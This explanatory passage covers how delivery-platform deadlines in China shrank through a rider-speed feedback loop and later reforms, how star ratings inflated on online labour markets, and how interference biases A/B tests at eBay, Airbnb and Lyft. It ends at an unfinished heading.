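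If the heavier weight falls on deliveries that arrive after the predicted time, the best prediction is one that 60 percent of deliveries would beat, because 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.4 × 1.8. If it falls on predictions that are too generous, only 40 percent would beat the best prediction. Meituan's description fits either reading. In Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020), the researchers Hai Wang and Hao Sun say the aim was to make predictions err on the early side. Riders usually had to deliver 97 percent of orders on time, far more than either share, so reaching that level required added minutes or hurrying by the riders.

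Most of what is known about the penalties comes from Lai's *外卖骑手，困在系统里* ("Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System"), which the Chinese magazine Renwu published in September 2020 after nearly six months of reporting. Full-time riders belonged to local delivery stations. If more than 3 percent of a station's orders were late, its rating and its fee per order fell. One Meituan rider in Hunan lost 0.1 yuan on every order if fewer than 98 percent were on time, and 0.2 yuan if fewer than 97 percent were. Part-time riders could lose half the delivery fee for being one second late.

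Bonuses also depended on punctuality. In one south-eastern city, a part-time Meituan rider who completed 200 orders in a week, with 97 percent on time, reached gold level and earned an extra 220 yuan. A rider with 200 orders could deliver six of them late. With a seventh, the rider's on-time rate would fall to 96.5 percent, and the rider would lose both the gold bonus and the silver one, which also required 97 percent.

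Lateness could also affect future work. Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China’s Takeout Platforms Vow to ‘Do Better’* reports that riders with higher rankings got priority in choosing orders. Every 30 seconds, Meituan's dispatcher also estimates how late each new order would be with each available rider, and uses this as one of the scores for assigning the order.

Some customers saw an earlier delivery time than their riders did. A screenshot in Chuang's (2020) translation of Lai's article shows an expected delivery at 19:12 on the customer's phone and a deadline of 19:45 on the rider's. A rider who met Meituan's deadline could therefore arrive half an hour later than the customer expected, and the customer could then complain.

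### How a fast delivery could shorten the next deadline

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had met nearly a hundred riders, described a feedback loop to Lai. Riders hurry to avoid penalties, and each quick delivery adds a short time to the company's records. A model trained on those records then predicts shorter times, so riders have to hurry more to meet them.

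An invented example shows how quickly this could work. Suppose an order has a deadline of 45 minutes, riders finish 5 percent early to be safe, and the next deadline equals the time they achieved. After n rounds, the deadline is

45 × 0.95ⁿ minutes

The deadline falls to 42.8, 40.6, 38.6, 36.7 and then 34.8 minutes. Riders finish only about two minutes early each time, but after five rounds they have lost ten minutes. The size of the loss depends heavily on their safety margin. If they finished just 1 percent early, the deadline would still be 42.8 minutes after five rounds.

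Suppose the trip takes 40 minutes at legal speeds. From the third round on, riders can be on time only by breaking the rules. Wang and Sun point out in Sina Online that a model trained on delivery times can learn from a trip through red lights just as it can from a legal one.

Deadlines would stop getting shorter once riders could go no faster, because the records would then include late deliveries too. But penalties for lateness may weaken this limit. Riders who obey traffic rules and arrive late earn less, and if they quit or start breaking the rules, more of the records come from people who ride fast. An Ele.me rider in Beijing, whom Renwu called Zhu Dahe, followed the rules in his first months and lost pay for lateness every day. By 2020 he was rarely late in normal weather, and he thought riding against traffic was nothing compared with missing a deadline.

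Riders also had to make up time on the road for delays elsewhere. Some restaurants didn't start cooking until the rider arrived, and riders in office towers could wait more than ten minutes for a lift. If a rider spends 15 minutes of a 30-minute order waiting, cutting the deadline by three minutes reduces the total time by a tenth but the time left for riding by a fifth.

Some deadlines may have been too short from the start. A rider in Guizhou showed Lai a Meituan route that went against the traffic for nearly two kilometres. A video blogger who tried the job in Beijing found that the app gave her walking directions, which ignore one-way streets, and based her delivery time on the shortest route. A deadline calculated this way is based on an illegal trip even if no rider has ever made one, so removing dangerous trips from the training data wouldn't correct it.

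### Riders' records, managers' limits and better routes

The loop is partly documented. Meituan trained its model on past deliveries, and riders broke traffic rules to be on time. But Sun Ping was inferring what happened inside the company, and the engineers Lai approached refused to discuss the system. No published data show how much riders' rule-breaking shortened deadlines.

The clearest evidence of falling deadlines suggests that managers shortened them. Jin Zhuangzhuang, who ran a Meituan delivery station for three years, told Lai that the company sent three notices to speed up. The longest time allowed for a 3-kilometre delivery was an hour in 2016, 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 minutes in 2018. A single limit for a given distance, announced in a notice, looks more like a management decision than a prediction for each order. Managers may still have chosen the limit after seeing how fast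 riders were, in which case the feedback loop involved people as well as software.

The platforms had room to shorten the time limit. In November 2016, Meituan's founder, Wang Xing, said the average delivery took 28 minutes, less than half the limit for a 3-kilometre order that year. A lower limit therefore mattered most for orders that were already slow, such as those delayed by a kitchen or a lift, and didn't require every rider to go faster.

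Other reported cuts look more like what a learned model would produce, though a manager could also have made them. In October 2019, the shortest deadline Zhu had seen for a 2-kilometre order dropped from 32 minutes to 30. Around the same time, a long-distance rider in Chongqing saw the deadline for the same distance drop from 50 minutes to 35. These are individual recollections, but they agree with the industry figures, which show that the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016.

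Deliveries can also get faster without anyone riding dangerously. Liang and colleagues report that since Meituan introduced its current dispatch system in 2019, the distance couriers travel per order has fallen by 23.77 percent and average delivery time by 20.96 percent, or about eight minutes on a 40-minute delivery. Better assignment of orders could explain much of the time saved, because a rider who collects two meals from neighbouring restaurants for the same office building travels less for each.

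Nearly all the paper's authors work for Meituan, and they don't report whether riding speeds changed. The two percentages don't show whether they did, because distance per order falls whenever riders carry more orders at once. The gains came too late to explain the limits of 2016 to 2018, but Meituan had made earlier improvements. According to Lai, its engineers wrote in 2017 that four riders could deliver what had once taken five.

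More orders and more riders would also help shorten delivery times. Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants’ Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reports that Meituan attributed its higher profit from food delivery in 2019 partly to denser orders, which reduce riders' empty travel between one customer and the next restaurant. In the newspaper column *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, Huang (2020), an accounting professor in Hong Kong, argues that deadlines shortened partly because so many people became riders, but mainly because of machine learning. Huang gives no measurements to separate the two effects.

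Outsiders can't divide the ten minutes among these causes, but Meituan could measure the part due to dangerous riding. It has riders' location records, so it could remove trips faster than legal speeds allow, retrain the model and compare the deadlines. Wang and Sun proposed the same data cleaning as a fix.

### What the injury figures can show

Police in several cities published figures on accidents and casualties among delivery workers.

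| Place and period | Police figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, first half of 2017 | One food-delivery rider killed or injured every 2.5 days | Lai |
| Shanghai, 2017 | 117 accidents, 9 dead, 134 injured, parcel couriers included | Sina Online |
| Shenzhen, three months of 2017 | 12 riders killed or injured | Lai |
| Chengdu, seven months of 2018 | 196 accidents, 155 killed or injured | Lai |
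| Shanghai, first half of 2019 | 325 accidents, 5 dead, 324 injured, parcel couriers included | Caixin |

In Shanghai, injuries in six months of 2019 were more than double those in all of 2017. The death rate rose much less, with nine deaths in 2017 and five in those six months of 2019. Police may have been recording more minor injuries, since deaths would probably have risen faster if riding had become far more dangerous.

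The totals also don't account for growth. Meituan alone delivered 2.5 billion orders in the third quarter of 2019, and a business with twice as many orders could have twice as many injuries without becoming more dangerous. Yao's *Delivery riders trending for wrong reasons* gives accident counts by company for the first half of 2019, including 109 for Meituan, but nobody can calculate accident rates without the number of orders or kilometres in Shanghai. None of the figures shows what deadline a rider had at the time of the crash.

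Riders' own accounts are better evidence that deadlines caused dangerous riding. One rider in Shanghai rode against the traffic on nearly every order and estimated that this saved him five minutes each time. Wei Lai, a Meituan rider, saw a car hit and kill another rider who had jumped a red light by a few seconds, but Wei didn't stop, because his own order was about to be late.

Riders paid by the order had a reason to hurry even without deadlines, because delivering fewer orders meant earning less. Another Shanghai rider estimated that obeying the traffic rules would halve the number he could deliver in a day. The vehicles added to the danger. None of the nearly 30 riders Renwu spoke to had an electric bike that met the national standard, which sets a top speed of 25 kilometres an hour, and most of their bikes could reach about 40.

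A better test would compare similar neighbourhoods where Meituan shortened deadlines at different times, counting crashes per million orders before and after each change. Meituan would need to release its deadlines and order counts, and the police would need to identify which crashes happened during a delivery.

### Eight extra minutes and a rule against the strictest algorithm

Both companies responded the day after Renwu's article appeared. Ele.me said it would add a button that let customers give a rider five or ten more minutes, and would stop punishing lateness by riders with good records. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility on each order, and said it would extend deadlines or stop taking new orders in bad weather.

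Ele.me's button drew the most criticism. The Shanghai Consumer Council objected that the platform set the rules for riders, so customers shouldn't have to fix those rules. Riders are paid by the order, and a commenter quoted by Sixth Tone thought they would probably use the extra time to take more orders rather than slow down.

Adding minutes to the deadline also doesn't stop the loop. If Meituan had added eight minutes once to the 34.8-minute deadline in the example, and riders had kept finishing 5 percent early, the deadline would have fallen back to about 35 minutes after four more rounds.

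In July 2021, according to Sheehan and Du's *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (2022), seven government bodies told platforms not to use the "strictest algorithm" to assess riders and to adopt a moderate one with looser time limits. A broader regulation on recommendation algorithms, drafted the next month, included a vaguely worded clause requiring platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

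In September 2021 Meituan explained how it set deadlines. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), it calculated four times for each order and used the longest:

deadline = max(model's prediction, city time, step-by-step time, distance time)

Meituan calls the last three protection times. The city time reflects local geography and traffic, the step-by-step time reflects how long each stage usually takes, and the distance time depends mainly on how far the rider has to go.

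This rule can stop the loop. With a fixed distance time of 40 minutes, the deadline in the example would fall to 40.6 minutes after two rounds and then stay at 40, however low the model's prediction went. But a distance time of 30 minutes would have made no difference in those five rounds. The step-by-step time could also shrink if Meituan updated it using records from riders who were rushing. Caixin doesn't report how long any of the protection times are or when Meituan began using them. If Meituan was already using them in 2019, they didn't prevent the cuts that riders described.

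A year earlier, Wang and Sun had called for a stricter minimum delivery time, one that optimisation could not lower and that always assumed riders would obey traffic law. A trip that takes 40 minutes to ride legally could then never have a 35-minute deadline.

Meituan also said it was working on allowing extra time for holiday rushes, extreme weather and slow restaurants, and on showing customers a range of delivery times instead of an exact minute. Caixin noted that neither change clearly dealt with unsafe routes.

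The regulation led both companies to file descriptions of their algorithms in a public registry. Meituan repeated that it used the longest of four estimated times, and Ele.me stated that it did not use the minimum delivery time and let riders ask for more time in difficult conditions. These descriptions are too general for a rider to check whether a particular deadline is reasonable. But Sheehan and Du report that an employee at one of the companies confirmed that adjusting the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority. Riders had little power to demand such changes, since police detained some who tried to organise strikes.

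### Points instead of fines

In April 2025 Ele.me signed an agreement with representatives of its Shanghai riders covering pay, dispatch, delivery times and routes. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, calls it China's first agreement on platform algorithms and labour rules. The company, since renamed Taobao Instant Commerce, says it now adjusts the time allowed for longer trips according to conditions and pairs long deliveries with short ones nearby.

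Taobao also replaced fines for lateness with a "Service Score" in dozens of cities, including Shanghai. Riders gain points for on-time deliveries and lose them for late ones. By December 2025, Meituan was testing points instead of fines in more than 70 cities, and the online retailer JD.com had announced a similar trial in 25. Taobao expected to extend its scheme nationwide soon. Because these were still trials, riders in different cities probably began 2026 under different rules.

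Wang Haisu, a Shanghai traffic officer, told Li that police handling violations had found the algorithm affected riders' delivery times and pay, which led them to run red lights and ride against traffic. Li reports that violations and accidents among riders fell after the new algorithm came in. This fits the officer's explanation, but Li gives no numbers, time period or comparison with riders for other companies. The platform had also begun selling riders discounted helmets that let them accept orders by voice, which may have prevented some crashes.

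Che Zhenyu, who has delivered food in Shanghai for seven years, said the app had stopped suggesting routes against the traffic after the change and now allowed for traffic jams and slow kitchens. Che is a team leader, and his experience may not be typical, but correcting the routes removes a cause of dangerous riding that changing the penalties alone would not.

Points can put less pressure on riders than fines, because one late delivery may not cost them any money. Suppose a rider earns one point for each punctual order, loses five for each late one, and needs 800 points in a month for a 300-yuan bonus. A rider with 900 punctual orders and 10 late ones has 850 points and can wait at a red light without risking the bonus. With 18 late orders, the same rider has 810 points. Two more would bring the score down to 800, and a third would cost the rider 300 yuan, far more than a typical delivery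 fee. The rider could regain the points from that third late order with five punctual ones, but would have to work longer.

Meituan's 2020 levels already worked much like this, and a single late order could cost a rider a large bonus. Taobao says its new score lets riders earn more for hard work and good service, so points still affect income. How much pressure the points create depends on the number needed for a bonus, the money at stake and whether riders lose points for delays they couldn't prevent. Smaller, more gradual rewards would avoid the sudden loss at a threshold. Wang and Sun suggested checking a rider's traffic violations first, so that nobody with too many could earn a bonus for speed.

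Changing the penalty doesn't by itself change how a company calculates deadlines. If riders still hurry to protect their points and the model is still trained on their delivery times, deadlines can keep shrinking unless a long enough minimum applies. But riders who no longer fear a fine may slow down, and training the model on their longer times could lengthen deadlines.

In November 2025 Meituan ran a television advertisement about a courier who often stops to photograph dogs and people. One viewer asked whether the courier wasn't afraid of being fined for lateness.

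## Star ratings that rise without better service

A platform can time a delivery, but it usually has to ask the customer whether a driver was polite or a freelancer wrote good code. The answers affect who gets work. Nguyen (2026), in *Suspicious Perfection*, notes that platforms use ratings to award badges and decide which sellers are most visible, and that a seller's ranking strongly affects whether buyers look at its offer. Airbnb's requirements for "Superhost" status include an average of at least 4.8 stars. On Uber and Lyft, according to *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), anything less than five stars puts a driver at risk of removal.

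If a platform removes drivers whose average falls below 4.6, a passenger who gives four stars for a decent but unremarkable ride pushes the driver towards removal, and few people want someone to lose a job over that. Customers may also fear complaints or retaliation. But high scores alone don't prove that raters are being generous, since most rides may be fine, so it helps to see how scores change over time.

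### From 3.74 stars to 4.85

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020), in *Reputation Inflation*, studied a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. They don't name the market, but *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* identifies it as oDesk. After each contract, the employer scores the freelancer from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including skill and communication, and the platform combines the scores into a weighted average. Neither side sees the other's score before giving its own, so a freelancer can't retaliate for a bad score by giving one.

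The average score rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Almost half of the increase came in the first year. The share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33 to 85 percent. Scores also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data on, including a home-rental platform and a rival labour market.

Scores rose for new and experienced freelancers, cheap and expensive contracts, and first and repeat hires, so a change in the mix of people or jobs can't explain the trend. But freelancers' work could have improved in all these groups. To test this, the researchers needed a second measure of satisfaction that gave employers less reason to be generous.

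They found one in a private question that the platform had added to its feedback form, which asked employers whether they would hire the freelancer again. The platform promised not to show the answers to freelancers or other employers. About 15 percent of employers answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4 percent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 percent gave four stars or more in public. In June 2014 the platform replaced the question with a private score from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, private scores fell while public scores for the same contracts rose slightly.

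Written comments provided a longer comparison. The researchers trained a model on early comments to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later ones. The actual average rose from 3.96 to 4.86 by early 2016, but the model predicted only 4.25 from the comments. The share of the rise due to lower standards was therefore

(4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

With a model trained on a larger set of later comments, the estimated share of the rise due to inflation was 57 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), put the share at 35 to 45 percent or more, and the published article, *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022), attributes "much" of the rise to inflation. The exact share depends on the method. A simpler check, which requires no model, is to compare the ratings given by employers who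 called the work "terrible". Their average rose from 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015.

The researchers consider their estimates conservative because written praise can inflate too. One employer called a job "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". But the estimates could also be too high. If busy employers increasingly typed "good job" whatever they thought, real improvements would not show up in the comments, and the calculation would count those improvements as inflation.

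### How generous scores make honest ones look worse

Filippas and colleagues explain the rise with a model of an employer who has received bad work. Telling the truth brings the employer some benefit b, such as the satisfaction of being honest. It also lowers the freelancer's future pay by Δw, and the employer feels a fraction c of that loss through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation. The employer gives a good score anyway if

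b ≤ cΔw

This explains why scores are high. The researchers argue that scores keep rising because a given low score does more damage as other scores go up.

Suppose good freelancers produce 10 mediocre jobs, while poor freelancers produce 10 mediocre jobs and 10 terrible ones. If employers give all of these jobs low scores, one in three low scores goes to a good freelancer. Now suppose four out of five employers start giving mediocre work full marks but still give terrible work low scores. Good freelancers then get 2 of the 14 low scores, or one in seven. A low score is now stronger evidence that a freelancer is poor, so an employer who honestly gives one for mediocre work does the freelancer more harm and has more reason to stop.

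This spiral happens only if employers still report terrible work. In the researchers' simplest model, all bad work is equally bad, and the penalty for a low score shrinks as more employers become generous, because a high score becomes less valuable. In their example, half of the freelancers succeed at 80 percent of jobs and the rest at 20 percent. The pay gap between a high and a low score is 36 percent of the value of a successful job if everyone is honest, and 18 percent if almost nobody is. Scores still rise in this model, because employers start out honest and become generous only after they receive bad work, but the rise slows and then stops.

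The platform provided a test in March 2015, when it announced that it would publish an average of each freelancer's private scores. It would update the average only after five new scores, so that freelancers usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but a low private score could now make it harder for a freelancer to get work.

Private scores began rising immediately, while the tone of the written comments barely changed. In the researchers' preferred estimate, the gap between the private score and the score predicted from the comments jumped by 0.07 points and then widened by 0.01 points a month, reaching about 0.2 points after a year. This increase is small on a ten-point scale, but the average was already above 9. The researchers conclude that many employers didn't want to hurt the freelancer. They acknowledge that freelancers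 may also have started telling employers that the private scores now mattered.

### What happens to a cut-off of 4.6 stars

Suppose an employer considers only freelancers who averaged at least 4.6 stars over their last ten jobs. Good freelancers do 90 percent of their jobs well, and poor ones 60 percent. In the first year, a job done well gets 5 stars and any other job gets 3, so a freelancer passes with at most two 3s. A few years later, four out of five badly done jobs also get 5 stars, though the freelancers work the same as before.

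| Scores | Jobs on record | Cut-off | Good freelancers who pass | Poor freelancers who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10 | 4.6 | 93% | 17% |
| Generous | 10 | 4.6 | over 99% | 96% |
| Generous | 10 | 5.0 | 82% | 43% |
| Generous | 50 | 4.9 | 92% | 23% |

The cut-off separated freelancers well in the first year but hardly separates anyone later. This is proxy drift, since neither the rule nor the work has changed. Raising the cut-off to a perfect 5 recovers some of the lost information, but it excludes nearly a fifth of the good freelancers, and a single honest 3 then disqualifies someone. An employer can judge a freelancer from 50 inflated scores almost as well as from ten honest ones. Inflation therefore harms newcomers most, because they have no long record to set them apart.

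Filippas and colleagues found a similar loss of information in the real scores. The share of variation in scores that differences between freelancers did not explain rose from 32 percent in 2007 to 70 percent in 2016. This calculation assumes that the spread of freelancers' abilities stayed the same. If the worst freelancers had left the platform, the unexplained share would have risen even without rating inflation.

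### What employers can still learn from inflated scores

In INFORMS's *Five-Star Rating?* (2022), Horton says that reputation systems, as currently designed, "sow the seeds of their own irrelevance". The study's figures suggest that ratings on this platform were still informative. Only about 5 percent of public scores above 4.75 appear to have come from employers who privately doubted they would hire the freelancer again, compared with 57 percent of lower scores. About a quarter of the dissatisfied employers gave a top score anyway.

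In *Learning from Online Ratings* (2023), Hui, Klein and Stahl are more optimistic about ratings on eBay. Filippas and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which at least half of eBay sellers had entirely positive feedback. But in a model calibrated to eBay data, Hui and colleagues find that after 25 transactions, ratings correctly identify a seller's type more than 95 percent of the time. Many freelancers, however, would need a long time to complete 25 contracts.

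Honest ratings can still fail to help customers choose. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025) report a large online experiment in which ratings helped consumers when everyone agreed which product was better, but not when tastes differed. Filtered ratings and personalised recommendations worked better when tastes differed. For example, an employer who wants a quick draft and one who wants careful work may need different freelancers, and neither can tell from an average rating which freelancer would suit them.

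### Repairs that can drift in turn

Raters stay candid in private feedback only while they believe it won't affect the worker. A platform could keep the scores secret and still use them to rank search results, but employers who found out would have the same reason to be generous as they did in March 2015.

Another way to reduce rating inflation is to change the question. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* cites a randomised trial on an online labour market in which answers such as "the best I have ever hired" significantly reduced inflation. An employer can't honestly say that about everyone, although the comment about the history of software development suggests that superlatives can inflate too. *Two is better than one* (2026) also treats the design of a rating scale as a way to change how people score, instead of correcting the scores afterwards.

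A simpler scale can also make ratings fairer. Jun and colleagues studied a platform that replaced five stars with a thumbs up or down, without announcing the change. According to Springer Nature Communities' *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers no longer found racial gaps in workers' ratings and income afterward. Murray, in an article for Rice University's business school, reports that they argue the loss of detail hardly matters because 85 percent of customers already give five stars. The findings on racial gaps are a good reason to prefer thumbs if the aim is fairness, but eBay's positive feedback percentages show that ratings on simple scales can bunch at the top too.

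A relative score is a rating minus the rater's average. A 4.6 from an employer who averages 4.2 becomes 0.4, while a 5 from an employer who gives everybody 5 becomes zero. This corrects for strictness, but it can't recover an opinion that the second employer never expressed. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* takes a related approach to restaurants, testing how well ratings from people who give lower averages predict quality. On the labour platform, freelancers can see how an employer scored earlier workers, so good freelancers might avoid strict employers if those employers' scores counted for more.

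Quotas can force raters to distinguish between people. The US Army, for example, lets senior raters give a "most qualified" rating to at most half of the officers they assess. But an employer who hires one freelancer a year can't apply such a rule.

Platforms could instead count how often employers rehire a freelancer. Rehiring costs money, so employers are less likely to do it out of kindness. But an employer may need only one logo, however good the designer, or may rehire a mediocre freelancer who is cheap. If rehires improved a freelancer's place in search results, freelancers could split one project into two contracts or discount the second. *Harvesting Ratings* models a similar tactic, in which firms temporarily cut prices to earn high scores from customers who are rating value for money.

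Platforms could also offer smaller rewards for a perfect score. Suppose 100 sellers honestly earn 5.0 stars and 90 of them are good, another 100 earn 4.9 and 80 are good, and 300 have lower ratings and 90 are good. If a badge for five stars leads half of the sellers in each lower group to buy enough fake reviews to qualify, the five-star group grows to 300, of whom 58 percent are good, compared with 80 percent of the 50 sellers left at 4.9. Nguyen proves that sufficiently large rewards for the top score can produce such a reversal, and that increasing them further makes the ratings as a whole less useful, even to buyers who know about the cheating. The proof assumes that good and bad sellers with the same honest rating find it equally easy to cheat.

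A platform may not want to fully fix its ratings. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) models a platform that can maximise its profit while sometimes giving bad sellers a good label, because it also earns money from their sales.

### AI-written reviews

Language models have made fake reviews cheaper to write, but the best recent evidence suggests that this has lowered ratings. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) analysed 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses. They compared reviews linked to a confirmed transaction with unverified ones just before and after OpenAI released new models or cut prices. In the week after these events, unverified reviews included more one-star and fewer five-star ratings than the comparison predicted. New models had a larger effect than price cuts.

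The researchers think firms may be using AI to attack competitors. Trustpilot may also be better at removing fake praise than fake complaints, which would leave a similar pattern. Trustpilot doesn't assign work, and this kind of attack would be harder on the labour platform, where only an employer who has completed a contract can leave a score.

AI-written text can also affect rankings when the reviewer is genuine. In *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026) used a language model to write hotel reviews that matched real TripAdvisor users' ratings. Recommendation systems trained on these reviews ranked hotels better than systems with no review text, but worse than systems trained on human-written reviews. If employers let AI write their comments, a platform that uses those comments to check its star ratings could lose information in a similar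 way.

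## Experiments that mistake moved business for new business

A platform can test whether a new algorithm beats the old one by running a randomised test, or A/B test, instead of relying on star ratings. Chance decides who gets each version. If the people with the new version take more trips or book more rooms, the company launches it for everyone.

A/B tests at eBay usually assign people to groups by user ID or browser cookie, as Wang explains in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*. They rely on nobody's behaviour depending on which version other people got. This assumption often fails in a marketplace, because both groups draw on the same drivers, rooms or goods. The difference between the groups is then a poor estimate of how much business the new version would add.

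### A 50 percent gain that adds no trips

Suppose a city has 100 drivers who can serve a total of 100 trips an hour, and more than 100 riders want a car. In a test, a new dispatch algorithm sends out requests from half of the riders two seconds sooner. That half gets 60 trips and the other half gets 40, so the test reports a gain of 50 percent. After a full launch, every request goes out two seconds sooner, and the drivers still serve 100 trips an hour.

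Suppose a second algorithm leaves drivers in better places after each trip, which shortens the next pickup. When it handles half of the requests, drivers serve 106 trips an hour. Riders in both groups benefit from the better-placed cars, so each group gets 53 trips.

| New algorithm | Trips in its group | Trips in the other group | Test result | Trips after full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends requests sooner | 60 | 40 | +50% | 100 |
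| Positions drivers better | 53 | 53 | 0% | 110 |

A company that relies on the test will launch the useless algorithm and drop the good one. Repeated testing makes this worse. Suppose a team tries 20 versions whose true gains range from 0 to 2 percent, but taking drivers from the comparison group adds 0 to 40 percent to their measured results. The ranking will depend almost entirely on how many drivers each version takes. If an optimiser builds each new version on the last winner, it will favour versions that take drivers from the comparison group, and the gain from doing so disappears once the algorithm launches to everyone and there is no comparison group.

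### How large the error was at eBay, Airbnb and Lyft

In *Why Marketplace Experimentation Is Harder Than It Seems* (2014), Blake and Coey documented the problem in an eBay email marketing experiment. If an email leads someone to outbid a user who got no email in an auction, the test counts a sale gained in one group and a sale lost in the other, though the seller has sold only one item. In *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (2025), Holtz, Lobel and colleagues cite this study and a later one by Fradkin as evidence that simple tests can overstate an effect by up to 100 percent.

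Holtz and colleagues measured the error at Airbnb by running two tests of the same change at the same time. From 16 to 21 March 2019, Airbnb raised guest fees on some listings and lowered them on others. The researchers had grouped 2.6 million listings into about 8,000 clusters, based on which listings people tended to view in the same search session. In a quarter of the clusters, each listing was randomly assigned a fee separately. In the rest, every listing in a cluster got the same fee, so guests comparing similar places were less likely to see a mixture of higher and lower fees.

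The higher fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing in the listing-by-listing test and by 0.277 in the clustered test. About 20 percent of the first estimate, plus or minus 9 percentage points, was therefore interference. Guests who saw both fees could avoid the higher one by booking a similar place nearby, which they couldn't do if Airbnb raised fees everywhere. The true share was probably larger, because some guests in the clustered test still compared listings from different clusters.

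An error in this direction would make guests seem more sensitive to fees than they are, and Airbnb might set its fees too low. Dhaouadi, Johari and colleagues (2023), in *Price Experimentation*, show that a price test can even get the sign of the effect wrong. Suppose a platform sells 100 rooms a night at $100 and raises the price of half of them to $110. Many guests switch to the cheaper rooms, so the platform sells 40 rooms at $110 for $4,400 and 58 at $100 for $5,800. The higher price appears to cut revenue by 24 percent. But if the platform would still sell 95 rooms with every price at $110, revenue would rise from $10,000 to $10,450. The paper also shows that, in its model, an experimenter who splits the market equally can correct for this error completely.

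Lyft found a much larger error in a test of bonuses for drivers who moved to particular areas, described in *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (2021). On randomly chosen days Lyft offered no bonuses, and on the others it offered them to a random half of the drivers. Comparing the two groups of drivers suggested that the bonuses raised bookings by 39.7 percent, while comparing days with and without bonuses suggested a gain of 1.6 percent. Where an area already had enough cars, the drivers who came for a bonus mostly took riders from drivers without one.

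An inflated result doesn't always lead to a bad decision. *Experimental Design for Matching* (2026) cites research on cases in which interference biases the estimate but doesn't change the decision. For example, both of Lyft's comparisons favoured the bonuses, so if the bonuses had cost nothing, Lyft would have been right to launch them based on either figure. But if they had cost as much as a 5 percent rise in bookings was worth, Lyft would have lost money by relying on the first figure.

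### Separating the two versions by place or time

Clustering reduces interference but makes a test less precise. Airbnb's clustered test covered three times as many listings as the other test, yet its margin of error was almost the same. Bookings within a cluster tend to rise and fall together, for instance when a festival comes to town, so a thousand clustered listings provide much less information than a thousand picked at random.

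A switchback test alternates a whole city between the old and new versions of an algorithm. Kastelman and Ramesh (2018) explain that DoorDash uses switchbacks for dispatch because simple A/B tests are often ineffective there. Lyft also used a switchback to test its new matching algorithm in 2021. Azagirre and colleagues describe a simplified schedule that divides the week into pairs of hours. In each pair, one version is randomly assigned to the first hour and the other version runs in the second. The following week reverses every assignment, so each version runs once in every hour of the week, such as Monday at 8 a.m.

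Lyft discarded the data just before and after each switch. Because its measures settled slowly, it needed blocks longer than four hours to see the algorithm's full effect. A week contains 168 one-hour blocks but only 28 six-hour ones, so each new version of the algorithm took much longer to test.

A switchback test can be less precise than its number of rides suggests. Deliveries in the same area and hour share the same weather and the same shortage of couriers, so DoorDash usually averages them before comparing versions. A test with a million deliveries in 500 area-hour blocks then has 500 observations. Delarue and Karakolios (2025), in *Pricing Experiments in Matching Marketplaces under Interference*, mention a design that combines clustering with switchbacks, assigning versions by both place and time.

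Even long blocks may not separate the versions completely. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) reports a simulation of shared rides based on New York taxi records, with one copy of the city always using the new dispatch policy, one never using it and one switching it on and off. The policy used in one block affects where drivers are when the next begins, and this carryover may last indefinitely.

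Switchbacks also work badly when people take a long time to respond. Airbnb guests often return to the site over days or weeks before they book, so one guest could see both versions. Frequent switching also gives DoorDash couriers little time to learn a new system. In *Balancing Network Effects, Learning Effects, and Power in Experiments*, Feng and Bauman (2022) describe a conflict at DoorDash between limiting interference, giving people time to learn and keeping enough precision to detect an effect.

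### Modelling the shared drivers

Lyft couldn't test its new bonus system with a switchback, because the system changed the look of the app and Lyft wanted to know its long-term effects. Instead, Lyft gave the system to half the drivers and used a model to correct for interference.

If a rider had five drivers with the new system nearby and three without it, the model estimated that about ten drivers would be nearby if every driver had the system, and six if none did. A second model, trained by Lyft on past data, then predicted how likely the rider was to request a ride in each case. If six drivers were already enough, four more made little difference to that likelihood, no matter how many trips the drivers with the new system had taken from the others.

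Lyft checked this method on the earlier bonus test. The model estimated a gain of 1.2 percent, close to the 1.6 percent from comparing days and far from the 39.7 percent from comparing drivers. Lyft then used the model to estimate that the new system raised bookings by slightly more than half a percent, and launched the system in all 320 of its cities. This approach keeps the large sample of an ordinary test, but the estimate depends on the model, which Lyft could check only on a similar product.

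Bright, Delarue and Lobel (2022), in *Reducing Marketplace Interference Bias Via Shadow Prices*, correct the estimate using information from the matching algorithm. They prove that an ordinary test systematically overestimates the effect of a change that moves demand in the same direction for every type of request. Their method instead values each additional request at its shadow price, which is how much one more request would raise the total value of the best matching. If an extra request leads to a $10 trip but takes a driver from an $8 trip, it is worth $2. If every driver is busy and all trips have the same value, an extra request is worth nothing, and the method correctly reports no gain.

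In a simulation with New York ride data, this estimate nearly matched the true effect. But the method works only if the new version doesn't change the matching algorithm, so it can test coupons or notifications but not a new dispatch rule like the one that won 60 trips out of 100. Bright worked at Lyft.

### Choosing which side to randomise

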